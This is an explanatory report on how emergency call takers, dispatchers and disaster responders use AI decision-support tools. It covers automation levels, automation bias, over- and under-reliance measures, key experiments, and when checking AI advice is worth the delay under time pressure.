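# Human–AI collaboration in emergency response: interfaces, automation bias and feedback

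## Where AI advice enters emergency response and what the human can do with it

Human–AI collaboration in emergency response means emergency staff working with software that transcribes, classifies, ranks or drafts for them. The staff include the call taker, who questions the caller and sets the priority, and the dispatcher, who assigns vehicles. In some centres one person does both jobs. Disaster response also involves image analysts, drone pilots and incident commanders, who run the response at the scene. Here, "operator" means anyone who receives the software's output and acts on it.

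Most AI software in emergency response is decision support, meaning it gives a person an alert, score, ranking, summary or answer, and the person makes the decision. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses that term for the tools that 911 centres are gradually adopting, and links their adoption to staff shortages and tight budgets.

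"AI" also needs a definition, because dispatch rooms used computers long before anyone there used the term. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians and reserved "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data: language models, risk predictors, image analysis and speech processing. They class a device that gives chest compressions at a fixed rate as automation because it doesn't learn from data. They acknowledge that some products combine the two.

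### One call, from pick-up to arrival

Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed. The call taker asks for the address, then whether she is awake and breathing, usually following a scripted protocol on the screen. If the answers suggest cardiac arrest, the call taker coaches him through chest compressions while a dispatcher sends an ambulance. AI can enter this sequence at four points.

Speech recognition can put a caller's words on the screen as they speak, and translation software can do the same when the caller and call taker share no language. Emergency calls are hard to transcribe because people shout, cry and talk over each other. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*. Two of the studies report a word error rate, which is roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. In one, which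 used simulated French calls, the general-purpose recogniser Whisper had a rate of 35.8%, and a model that researchers had tuned on similar calls had a rate of 16.1%. In the other, the best of three models had a rate of 42%. A wrong word can cause harm later because other software may use the transcript as input.

While a caller is still describing what happened, a classifier can score the conversation for signs of a particular condition and raise an alert. Researchers have studied cardiac arrest most. In an evaluation by Byrsell and colleagues, the software recognised 86% of arrests, and did so after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. Lee and colleagues, who summarise the evaluation, rate it at high risk of bias. Blomberg and colleagues examined the errors of a similar system and found that the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal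 breathing, or a language barrier. Dispatchers presumably also need the most help with those calls. Such tools are already used outside research. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

A model can then propose a priority for the call. Setting the priority too high (over-triage) ties up an ambulance that someone else may need, while setting it too low (under-triage) leaves a sick person waiting. In a study by Wang and colleagues, also from the review, the model over-triaged 31.1% of cases, compared with 45.7% for call-centre specialists, but under-triaged 8.1%, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary ambulance trips a service would accept to avoid one dangerous delay.

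The last step is choosing which vehicle to send. The dispatcher sees the free units on a map, and software can rank them by predicted travel time or propose moving idle ambulances towards districts where it forecasts demand. Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, found that studies of such repositioning often report mean response times 10–20% shorter than with fixed stations. The dispatcher may also be able to send a drone. Jamal Chu and colleagues estimated that a model that predicts when the ambulance will arrive could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes by showing when a drone with a defibrillator would get there sooner. They based this estimate on past data and did not use the model to dispatch drones.

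The crew receives the details by radio and on a terminal in the vehicle and, as Hou and colleagues describe, starts to form a picture of the scene on the way. An error missed in the dispatch room therefore becomes part of that picture before the paramedics arrive.

### The same thing in a disaster

An earthquake or a large fire creates thousands of problems at once, and much of the evidence comes as images. Software can compare satellite or aerial images and mark each building by its likely damage, so an analyst knows where to look first. Drones can carry detectors that search for people; Papyan and colleagues worked on one that picks out screams. In areas prone to wildfire, image recognition can scan the feed from tower cameras for smoke and send suspect frames to a person. Language-model assistants for incident commanders include DisasterResponseGPT, whose developers gave it response guidelines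 so that it could draft several plans of action within seconds for a human to check.

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies and sorts them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. AIDR, one of the few examples with results from a real disaster, is a platform on which volunteers label a small set of tweets and a model learns from them to sort the rest. During an earthquake in Pakistan, it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The review was meant to exclude purely theoretical papers, but it describes several of the works it includes as mainly conceptual, so it is a better guide to what researchers have proposed than to what rescue teams use.

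### The loop

All of these cases, from the kitchen to the earthquake, have the same structure:

1. **Input.** The system receives call audio, typed notes, a location, an image.
2. **Machine output.** It produces a transcript, an alert, a score, a ranking or a draft.
3. **Display.** The output reaches the operator as a pop-up, a colour, a line in a list. An alert behind another window might as well not exist.
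4. **Human judgement.** The operator weighs the output against everything else they know, or does not.
5. **Action.** Someone starts compressions, queues the call, sends a team.
6. **Outcome.** The paramedics find a patient in cardiac arrest, or one who fainted. The person who took the call may never hear which.
7. **Correction.** Somebody records that the machine or the operator was wrong, and the record changes something or sits in a file.

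In this report, a feedback loop is a cycle in which decisions shaped by a model become data that later change the model, the operators or both.

At the fourth step, the operator can accept, query, override or ignore the output, and what each action means depends on what the output is.

| Output | Accept | Query | Override | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated line: "she is breathing" | Enter it in the record | Put the question to the caller again in other words | Strike the line and bring in an interpreter | Carry on from the caller's tone of voice |
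| Cardiac arrest alert | Start compression instructions | Ask the caller to watch her chest | Mark the alert as false | Leave it on the screen and continue the script |
| Low priority score | Queue the call | Open the answers behind the score | Raise the priority | Set a priority without reading the score |
| Recommended ambulance | Send it | Check why it ranks first | Send another | Assign from the map as before |
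| Damage map with a street marked intact | Leave the street off the search list | Compare the image from before the storm | Re-mark the street | Send teams where the radio reports come from |

Overriding and ignoring AI advice can lead to the same action, but a well-built system logs an override as a decision against the advice. Ignoring an alert often leaves nothing in the log, so a supervisor cannot tell whether the operator judged it wrong or never saw it. Querying takes seconds, and the software has to offer something to query. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Domfeh and Dancy, surveyed interaction patterns, found that simple ones dominate, and recommended more interactive ones. A two-way query interface lets the operator question or correct the system during the task and lets the system question the operator.

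### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels between

With a human in the loop, the software's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, the software proposes Ambulance 12, and the dispatcher must click to send it. A human on the loop supervises instead, so the software sends Ambulance 12 by itself while the dispatcher watches and can call it back.

Engineers have a finer scale for this, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 in work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its best-known wording comes from Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 one suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level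 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 the person has no part. Decision support covers levels 2 to 4, human in the loop extends to level 5, and human on the loop begins at level 6.

Some emergency centres have gone past level 5 for narrow tasks. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call taker is available, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Presumably, nobody approves the result at that moment.

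Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also pointed out that a single level of automation is not enough to describe a system. They separated four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For example, a dispatch centre may leave every choice of vehicle to a person but automate transcription to a very high level, with nobody approving the transcript word by word. A human can therefore make every decision in a centre where software has already selected most of what that person sees.

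Hou and colleagues cite research on the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who perform the task themselves, because their attention drifts. They lose situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. An approval button alone cannot fix this, because a click doesn't show that the person understood the situation.

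### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error means following machine advice that is wrong. For example, a caller says "she's not breathing right", but the software transcribes it as "she's breathing all right" and proposes a low priority. The call taker accepts this despite having heard the caller correctly. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the cardiac arrest alert does not go off, and a call taker who has come to rely on it does not ask about breathing.

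Over-reliance is following wrong advice, so every commission error is a case of it. Automation bias is one explanation for over-reliance, but not the only one. A call taker on a bad line may follow a wrong score because they have no better information. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. For example, a call taker might dismiss a correct cardiac arrest alert because the husband says his wife is snoring, when he is hearing the gasping that can continue for minutes after the heart stops.

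Compliance, the share of cases in which operators follow the advice, right or wrong, doesn't measure how well they distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose 90 of 100 pieces of advice are right. An operator with perfect judgement follows those 90 and rejects the other 10, for a compliance of 90%. An operator who rejects 10 at random has the same compliance, even though on average nine of the 10 rejected pieces were right.

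### What an alert is worth

Whether it is unwise to dismiss an alert depends on how often such alerts are true. Three easily confused measures are relevant here. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be true, and it is the only one of the three that an operator experiences directly.

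Lee and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and a positive predictive value of 17.8% for the cardiac arrest alert in a live trial in Copenhagen. The positive predictive value is low because cardiac arrest is rare. These percentages imply about 66 arrests in every 10,000 calls. The system would flag 85% of the 66, or 56, and wrongly flag 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or 258. Of the 314 alerts, 56 would be real, which is 17.8%. If arrests were ten times as common, about 70% of alerts would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

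Accuracy, the share of all calls that the system gets right, is misleading here. Software that never raised an alert would be right on 99.3% of those 10,000 calls but miss every arrest, while the Copenhagen system would score 97.3%. High accuracy figures in disaster papers can mislead in the same way. For example, Domfeh and Dancy quote 99% accuracy for wildfire detection from an earlier review, but without the share of images that contained a fire, nobody can work out how many false alarms a watch officer would face.

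Developers can lower the alert threshold to catch more cardiac arrests, but this also produces more false alarms. Lee and colleagues argue that missing an arrest is serious enough to require high sensitivity, but that too many false alarms wear down the people who receive them, so each dispatch task needs its own balance.

### How common the tools are

A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, *Survey*, December 2026). Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

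The 42% is best read as a ceiling on actual use, because it includes centres that are still deciding. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) covers research by APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, which sells AI to 911 centres and so has an interest in AI use looking widespread. The two articles appeared within a day of each other and list the same priority uses, so they very likely describe the same survey, though this is an inference. If they do, the higher figure probably comes from including centres that are "exploring" AI, which can mean much less than running a pilot. The 740 professionals surveyed may also represent fewer than 740 centres, because several colleagues from one large centre can answer.

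The vendor Carbyne ran an earlier survey with the professional association NENA, as NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) explains. It also reported a figure of 42%, but this was the share of centres not yet using AI and interested in doing so. Among centres that had adopted AI, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, one in four used live transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Few adopters, then, had let AI influence a call's priority.

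### How good the research is

Lee and colleagues searched six databases for work published from January 2021 to August 2026 and selected 18 studies from 692 records. Eleven built a model from past calls and tested it on data from the same source. None of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere (external validation) or checked its calibration, meaning whether one in five patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. The reviewers rated all eleven at high risk of bias. A centre in another city, with different accents and a different protocol, has little reason to expect the published figures to hold.

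Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, were the main model in just two studies, and both used simulated calls or written scenarios. One tested GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. The review left out conference papers and preprints, where much computer science research first appears, so it probably undercounts recent work of this kind.

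A broader search found much the same. Miles and colleagues counted 236 publications on AI in ambulance and other out-of-hospital care between 2013 and 2024, 32 of them about dispatch. Fewer than 15% of the 236 reported a working clinical deployment, and fewer than 5% reported a sustained deployment that had been evaluated.

Research has also focused on different tools from the ones being purchased. Eleven of the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review are about recognising or classifying the patient's condition, mostly from records of past calls. The 911 staff in the December survey put tools for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls first, but the review has little on those tools beyond word error rates.

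## Why people accept wrong machine advice

The call taker in the earlier example heard the caller correctly but still accepted a low priority based on a faulty transcript. Psychologists have proposed several causes that could lead a trained person to accept this error, and these causes probably act together on a real call.

Testing a proposed priority takes more effort than reading it, because it means recalling the caller's words, asking another question and weighing the answer. Under what psychologists call the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, people tend to put as little thought into a decision as they can, and a finished answer on a screen lets them do so. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, cites earlier work by Lyell and Coiera that found more undue trust where outputs were harder to verify.

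People also expect machines to analyze information better than humans do. Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to predict how an automated aid and a human assistant would perform, and most expected the aid to do much better. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take this as a sign of how easily people's trust in a machine can stop matching its performance.

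Responsibility also affects whether people accept wrong advice. People who share a task often put less effort into it ("social loafing"), and a call taker may treat the software as the colleague who is keeping watch. Employers can add to this by making operators justify overriding the score but not following it. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues, who mention the survey, don't count this as automation bias because these users weren't misled about the tools, but the effect on the decision can be the same.

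Finally, machine output draws attention away from the raw evidence. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper about engineers who review AI-written hazard analyses, argues that checking what the AI found is a limited task with visible progress, while looking for what it missed has no obvious end. Siddique estimates, without measurements, that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort checking the AI's findings. An incident commander reviewing a machine-drafted evacuation plan would have the same tendency, and might correct the listed roads without checking whether the plan left out a district.

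### Mental shortcut or misplaced trust

Researchers disagree about the main reason people accept wrong machine advice. On one account, automation bias is a mental shortcut. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it in 1998 as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In this view, operators never gather the contrary evidence, so their opinions about the machine's intelligence matter little. If this is right, errors should rise when checking gets harder and mostly disappear when someone puts the contrary evidence in plain view.

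The other explanation is that operators trust the machine more than its performance warrants. They can see that the evidence contradicts the advice and still follow the advice. If so, errors should depend on the system's reputation, or even on whether it is labelled "AI", and displaying the evidence prominently should help much less.

Jovchevski and colleagues count both patterns as automation bias, calling the first weak and the second strong. In either case, the operator must have had practical access to contrary evidence, so a call taker on a bad line with nothing better to go on than a wrong score doesn't count as biased.

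### The flight-monitoring experiments

Research on the subject began in aviation. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. Some pilots had an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine, and three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, then ran a more tightly controlled experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA, published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, the final report to NASA.

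In an experiment by Skitka, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target on a screen, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, missed six events, and was wrong six times.

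| Average errors per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 | about 0 |
| All 100 events | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The aid removed about 11 errors and added about six. The students who had it did better overall, and this is easy to forget because the added errors are so striking: with an accurate gauge in front of them, they followed wrong instructions 65% of the time. Only one of them followed none. (The figure of about zero in the last column follows from the other totals, since nobody without an aid could obey it.)

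On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. That fits the shortcut account better than simple overtrust. But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it reduced their responsibility, followed more wrong instructions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.66. Those who estimated that it gave more bad instructions followed fewer. Skitka's text at one point states this last result backwards, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the measure was the estimated share of *failures*.

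A second person might catch what the first one misses, or might make things worse if people slacken because they are sharing the job. Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the second person made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no difference either. Teaching them about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors. The result for pairs is a concern for centres that rely on a second person to catch errors, though the study tested students in a laboratory, not a dispatcher and a supervisor who know each other's habits.

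### Whether people looked

A commission error can mean that someone never checked the gauge, or that they checked it and believed the aid instead. To separate the two, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose the more reliable source. A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01.

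Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the students in the written scenarios had no joystick to manage. They were also given the reliability of each source as a percentage, which a dispatcher listening to a caller doesn't have.

Later experiments found that people also followed advice when they had evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. In a financial game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, players judged from another player's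 record whether that person would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% took the risk without advice, but 44% did so when advice labelled as AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

People accept wrong machine advice both because they skip checking it and because they trust the machine too much. Earlier findings by Skitka's group suggest when each explanation applies. When the relevant data were easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When the data took work to find, vigilance and effort mattered much more. By that logic, a dispatcher who accepts the top-ranked ambulance without opening the map is taking a shortcut, while a call taker who has heard the caller and still accepts a wrong transcript is trusting it too much. A clearer map might help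 the dispatcher, but a clearer display would probably help the call taker less, because the call taker already has the evidence.

### Complacency and attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency together, though researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency means that people detect a system's malfunctions less well than they would if they did the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

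Skitka's joystick task is an example of this, and so is emergency dispatch. Suppose software monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest while the call taker types the address, calms the caller and listens to a radio. The call taker has to type the address right away but can put off checking the software, because it is usually right. After weeks without a problem, they check it even less. This habit is hard to break because it is sensible on almost every call.

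Their theory puts attention at the centre but also treats both phenomena as responses to overtrust, conscious or not. They admitted having little evidence on whether people who commit errors had undervalued the contrary information or had seen it without taking it in. Eye-tracking can show that a dispatcher looked at a gauge or a map, but not how the dispatcher interpreted it.

### The robot in the smoke

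The best-known emergency experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested members of the public rather than operators. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the volunteers completed a survey with the door closed, the team staged a fire by filling the corridor with artificial smoke and setting off the alarm. Outside the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

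"Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios" (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a guide robot during a simulated fire. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it perform badly. The researchers had expected people to distrust the robot after seeing it fail, as they had in earlier simulations that lacked a realistic emergency. They suggested that under pressure the robot became an authority figure. In further trials, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and participants began to question it, but some still followed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

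The result of 26 out of 26 doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. The researchers had asked the participants to follow the robot a few minutes earlier, and some may have thought the instruction still held. A back exit might well be the better one in a fire, so following the robot there wasn't plainly wrong. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, because the participants could see the problem.

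### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers have tested whether expertise, which Skitka's students lacked, protects doctors from accepting wrong advice. Bond and colleagues asked 30 physicians to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and made half of the single automated diagnoses wrong. Romeo and Conti report that wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Wrong AI scores cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

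The same thing happens with prescribing software. Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students use a simulated system and compared the effects of wrong advice and no advice. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%. The students also looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

People can dislike a system and still follow its wrong advice. In a study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from AI, but still relied on it. Operators' complaints about a system are therefore a poor guide to how they use it.

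In all these experiments, clinicians saw short outputs, such as a diagnosis, a score or an alert. A large language model can write a fluent paragraph explaining its answer, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive or might give an expert more chances to notice the error. It would therefore be a mistake to apply these percentages to language-model assistants in dispatch rooms.

The review is also more likely to include cases of people trusting machines too much than cases of people ignoring them, because Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and excluded studies that didn't address these topics.

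Even so, three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, with recommendations that agreed or disagreed with the officers' own judgement. The officers tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias of this kind can't explain the behaviour of Gaube's radiologists. It could still be the more common danger on an emergency line, where a call taker who already suspects that a caller is drunk will need little persuading to accept a low priority score.

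### What makes it better or worse

Professional experience mostly helps prevent commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, less experienced radiologists more often accepted a wrongly high risk score, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Specific training also seems to help. In a study by Kücking and colleagues, 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds, and those trained in wound care agreed less often with false recommendations.

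Reliance on AI advice doesn't fall steadily as people learn more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. A one-day course could plausibly move dispatchers from rejecting AI advice to relying on it too much.

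High workload and time pressure make over-reliance worse. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told that the system could make errors, but not when their responsibility was stressed.

A system with a good track record earns trust, which leads people to accept its advice even in the rare cases when it is wrong. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. Exposure to failure can therefore produce the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err reject its advice even where it outperforms them. Robinette's volunteers, however, still followed a robot that had got lost on the way to a meeting room, perhaps because that failure didn't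 seem to reveal much about how it would behave in a fire.

Automation bias also tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing when the AI missed a target than when it raised a false alarm. In emergency work, a miss is the worse error, because a false cardiac arrest alert at least gives the call taker something to examine.

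### Counting both kinds of error

The most common measure in the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed is agreement with wrong recommendations. It covers only half the problem. A full account needs two rates:

- **Over-reliance rate:** wrong advice followed, divided by all wrong advice.
- **Under-reliance rate:** right advice rejected, divided by all right advice.

In a hypothetical example, software at two dispatch centres recommends for or against sending an ambulance with advanced equipment. Each centre makes 100 decisions, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

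| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 93 | 74 |
| Right advice rejected | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 | 4 |
| **Compliance** | **94%** | **94%** |
| Over-reliance rate | 1 of 6 (17%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Under-reliance rate | 1 of 94 (1%) | 2 of 76 (3%) |
| Wrong decisions | 2 | 22 |

Compliance is the same at both centres, but Centre A's dispatchers catch most of the software's mistakes, while Centre B's approve nearly everything. But Centre A's over-reliance rate is based on only six pieces of wrong advice, so it would have doubled if dispatchers had accepted one more of them. Because good systems make few errors, measuring how people respond to those errors requires either many calls or deliberately planted mistakes.

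Researchers also use other measures, and the results can't be compared directly. Some count how often people switch their answer to match the AI's. The 38 spoiled estimates in Rosbach's experiment are 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI's advice was right. The much higher figure in Skitka's experiment, 65%, is a share of the wrong advice only.

For numerical judgements, researchers often use "weight of advice":

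weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a dispatcher expects an ambulance to take 12 minutes, the software predicts 8 and the dispatcher settles on 9, the weight given to the advice is (9 − 12) ÷ (8 − 12), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the dispatcher ignored the advice and 1 means full adoption, but the weight does not measure whether the advice was good.

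Any of these measures also needs a baseline, because some people who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The fairest comparison is with similar people who see the same cases without advice, as in Skitka's experiment. Comparing cases with wrong advice to cases with right advice exaggerates the harm, because right advice makes people perform better than they would alone.

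### When following the machine is rational

Arguably, much of this isn't bias. If a system is right more often than the operator, following it is good policy, even if it leads to a few bad outcomes. Skitka's own data partly support this argument. A student who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, compared with an average of 84 for students without an aid.

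Students could also have used the aid as a prompt and then glanced at the gauge, which was accurate and on the same screen. That could have prevented most of the added errors. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so if they were saving their attention for the joystick, it helped little.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and clearly outperforms people on a task they can't verify in a reasonable time. But they deny that low confidence in one's own judgement is enough. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy but isn't sure. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but follows its high-risk label anyway because it has generally been accurate. They call this biased if the label proves wrong. The outcome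 seems the wrong test, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Their better argument is that the officer knew why the system was weak on this applicant and ignored that knowledge.

In an emergency call, too, average accuracy is the right guide only when nothing sets the current call apart. Suppose that 95% of a system's low-priority recommendations are right. The caller then uses a phrase that is ten times as common when a low priority is wrong as when it is right, and the software does not detect it. The phrase raises the odds that the recommendation is wrong from 5:95 to 50:95, or about a one in three chance. The recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong, but that much risk of leaving a seriously ill patient in the queue justifies asking whether her chest is moving.

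## What time pressure does to checking

Asking whether a patient's chest is moving takes perhaps ten seconds, which a call taker can easily spare on a quiet night. When other callers are waiting, asking makes them wait longer, so the call taker has a good reason to skip the question.

### The ten-second target in Oslo

Norwegian regulations say that emergency medical centres should answer 90% of calls to 113, the medical emergency number, within 10 seconds. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers at the Oslo centre, which takes more than 260,000 emergency calls a year. The dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, both question callers and set priorities. They used cards that match symptoms to priorities and had no AI support, but any AI tool would have to work under the same conditions.

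The target covers only how quickly dispatchers pick up the phone, but it also shortens their decisions, because a dispatcher who is still talking can't answer the next call. The dispatchers told Jamtli and colleagues that the centre often missed the target and that this forced them to decide quickly. They asked about symptoms and dropped questions about medical history and medication, which most of them considered highly relevant when they suspected a stroke. They could seldom consult a colleague or the on-call doctor, because everyone was busy. Asking an extra question and getting a second opinion are also the two easiest ways to catch a wrong AI score.

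An earlier study by the same group found that when the centre missed a stroke, the median assessment had lasted only 55 seconds. Haste may have caused some of those misses, but the short calls could also have resulted from the misjudgement, since a caller who reports only vague dizziness gives a dispatcher little reason to stay on the line.

Many of the dispatchers also followed the symptom cards against their own judgement and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary. One had learned that "if we follow the dispatch protocol, we are within acceptable limits". They attributed this more to training and fear of complaints than to time pressure. Still, a dispatcher who defers to a symptom card may well defer to an AI score too.

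### When a check is worth the delay

Skipping a check isn't always a mistake. A check pays when

p × d × H > D

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and D is the average harm done by the delay. The gain comes only on the occasions when the advice is wrong and the check catches it, but every check causes a delay.

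The table applies the rule to two cases, using invented numbers. In the first, software raises a cardiac arrest alert, and the call taker can start compression instructions at once or spend 30 seconds confirming the arrest. Harm is measured in percentage points of survival chance. In the second, software recommends where to send the only free repair crew after a storm, and the coordinator can spend ten minutes phoning round to check first. Harm is measured in hours that homes spend without power.

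| Invented numbers | Cardiac arrest alert | Repair crew |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is wrong (p) | 80% | 10% |
| Chance a check finds the error (d) | 90% | 60% |
| Harm avoided (H) | 0.5 points | 20,000 home-hours |
| Expected gain from checking | 0.36 points | 1,200 home-hours |
| Average harm of delay (D) | 0.8 points | 500 home-hours |
| Better choice | Act at once | Check |

A patient who really is in arrest loses 4 points from the delay caused by checking, but only one alert in five is real, so the average loss is 0.8 points per alert. Needless compressions on someone whose heart is beating count as a loss of 0.5. Accepting every alert without checking is therefore the right choice, even though four in five are false, which is close to the rate in the Copenhagen trial. With these numbers, about nine alerts in ten would have to be false before checking became the better choice.

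The repair software is wrong far less often, but accepting its advice without checking is still a mistake, because an error leaves 5,000 homes without power for four extra hours, while a check by phone delays repairs to 3,000 homes by ten minutes. Accepting the advice unchecked would be better if the software were wrong less than about 4% of the time, or if the phone calls took half an hour.

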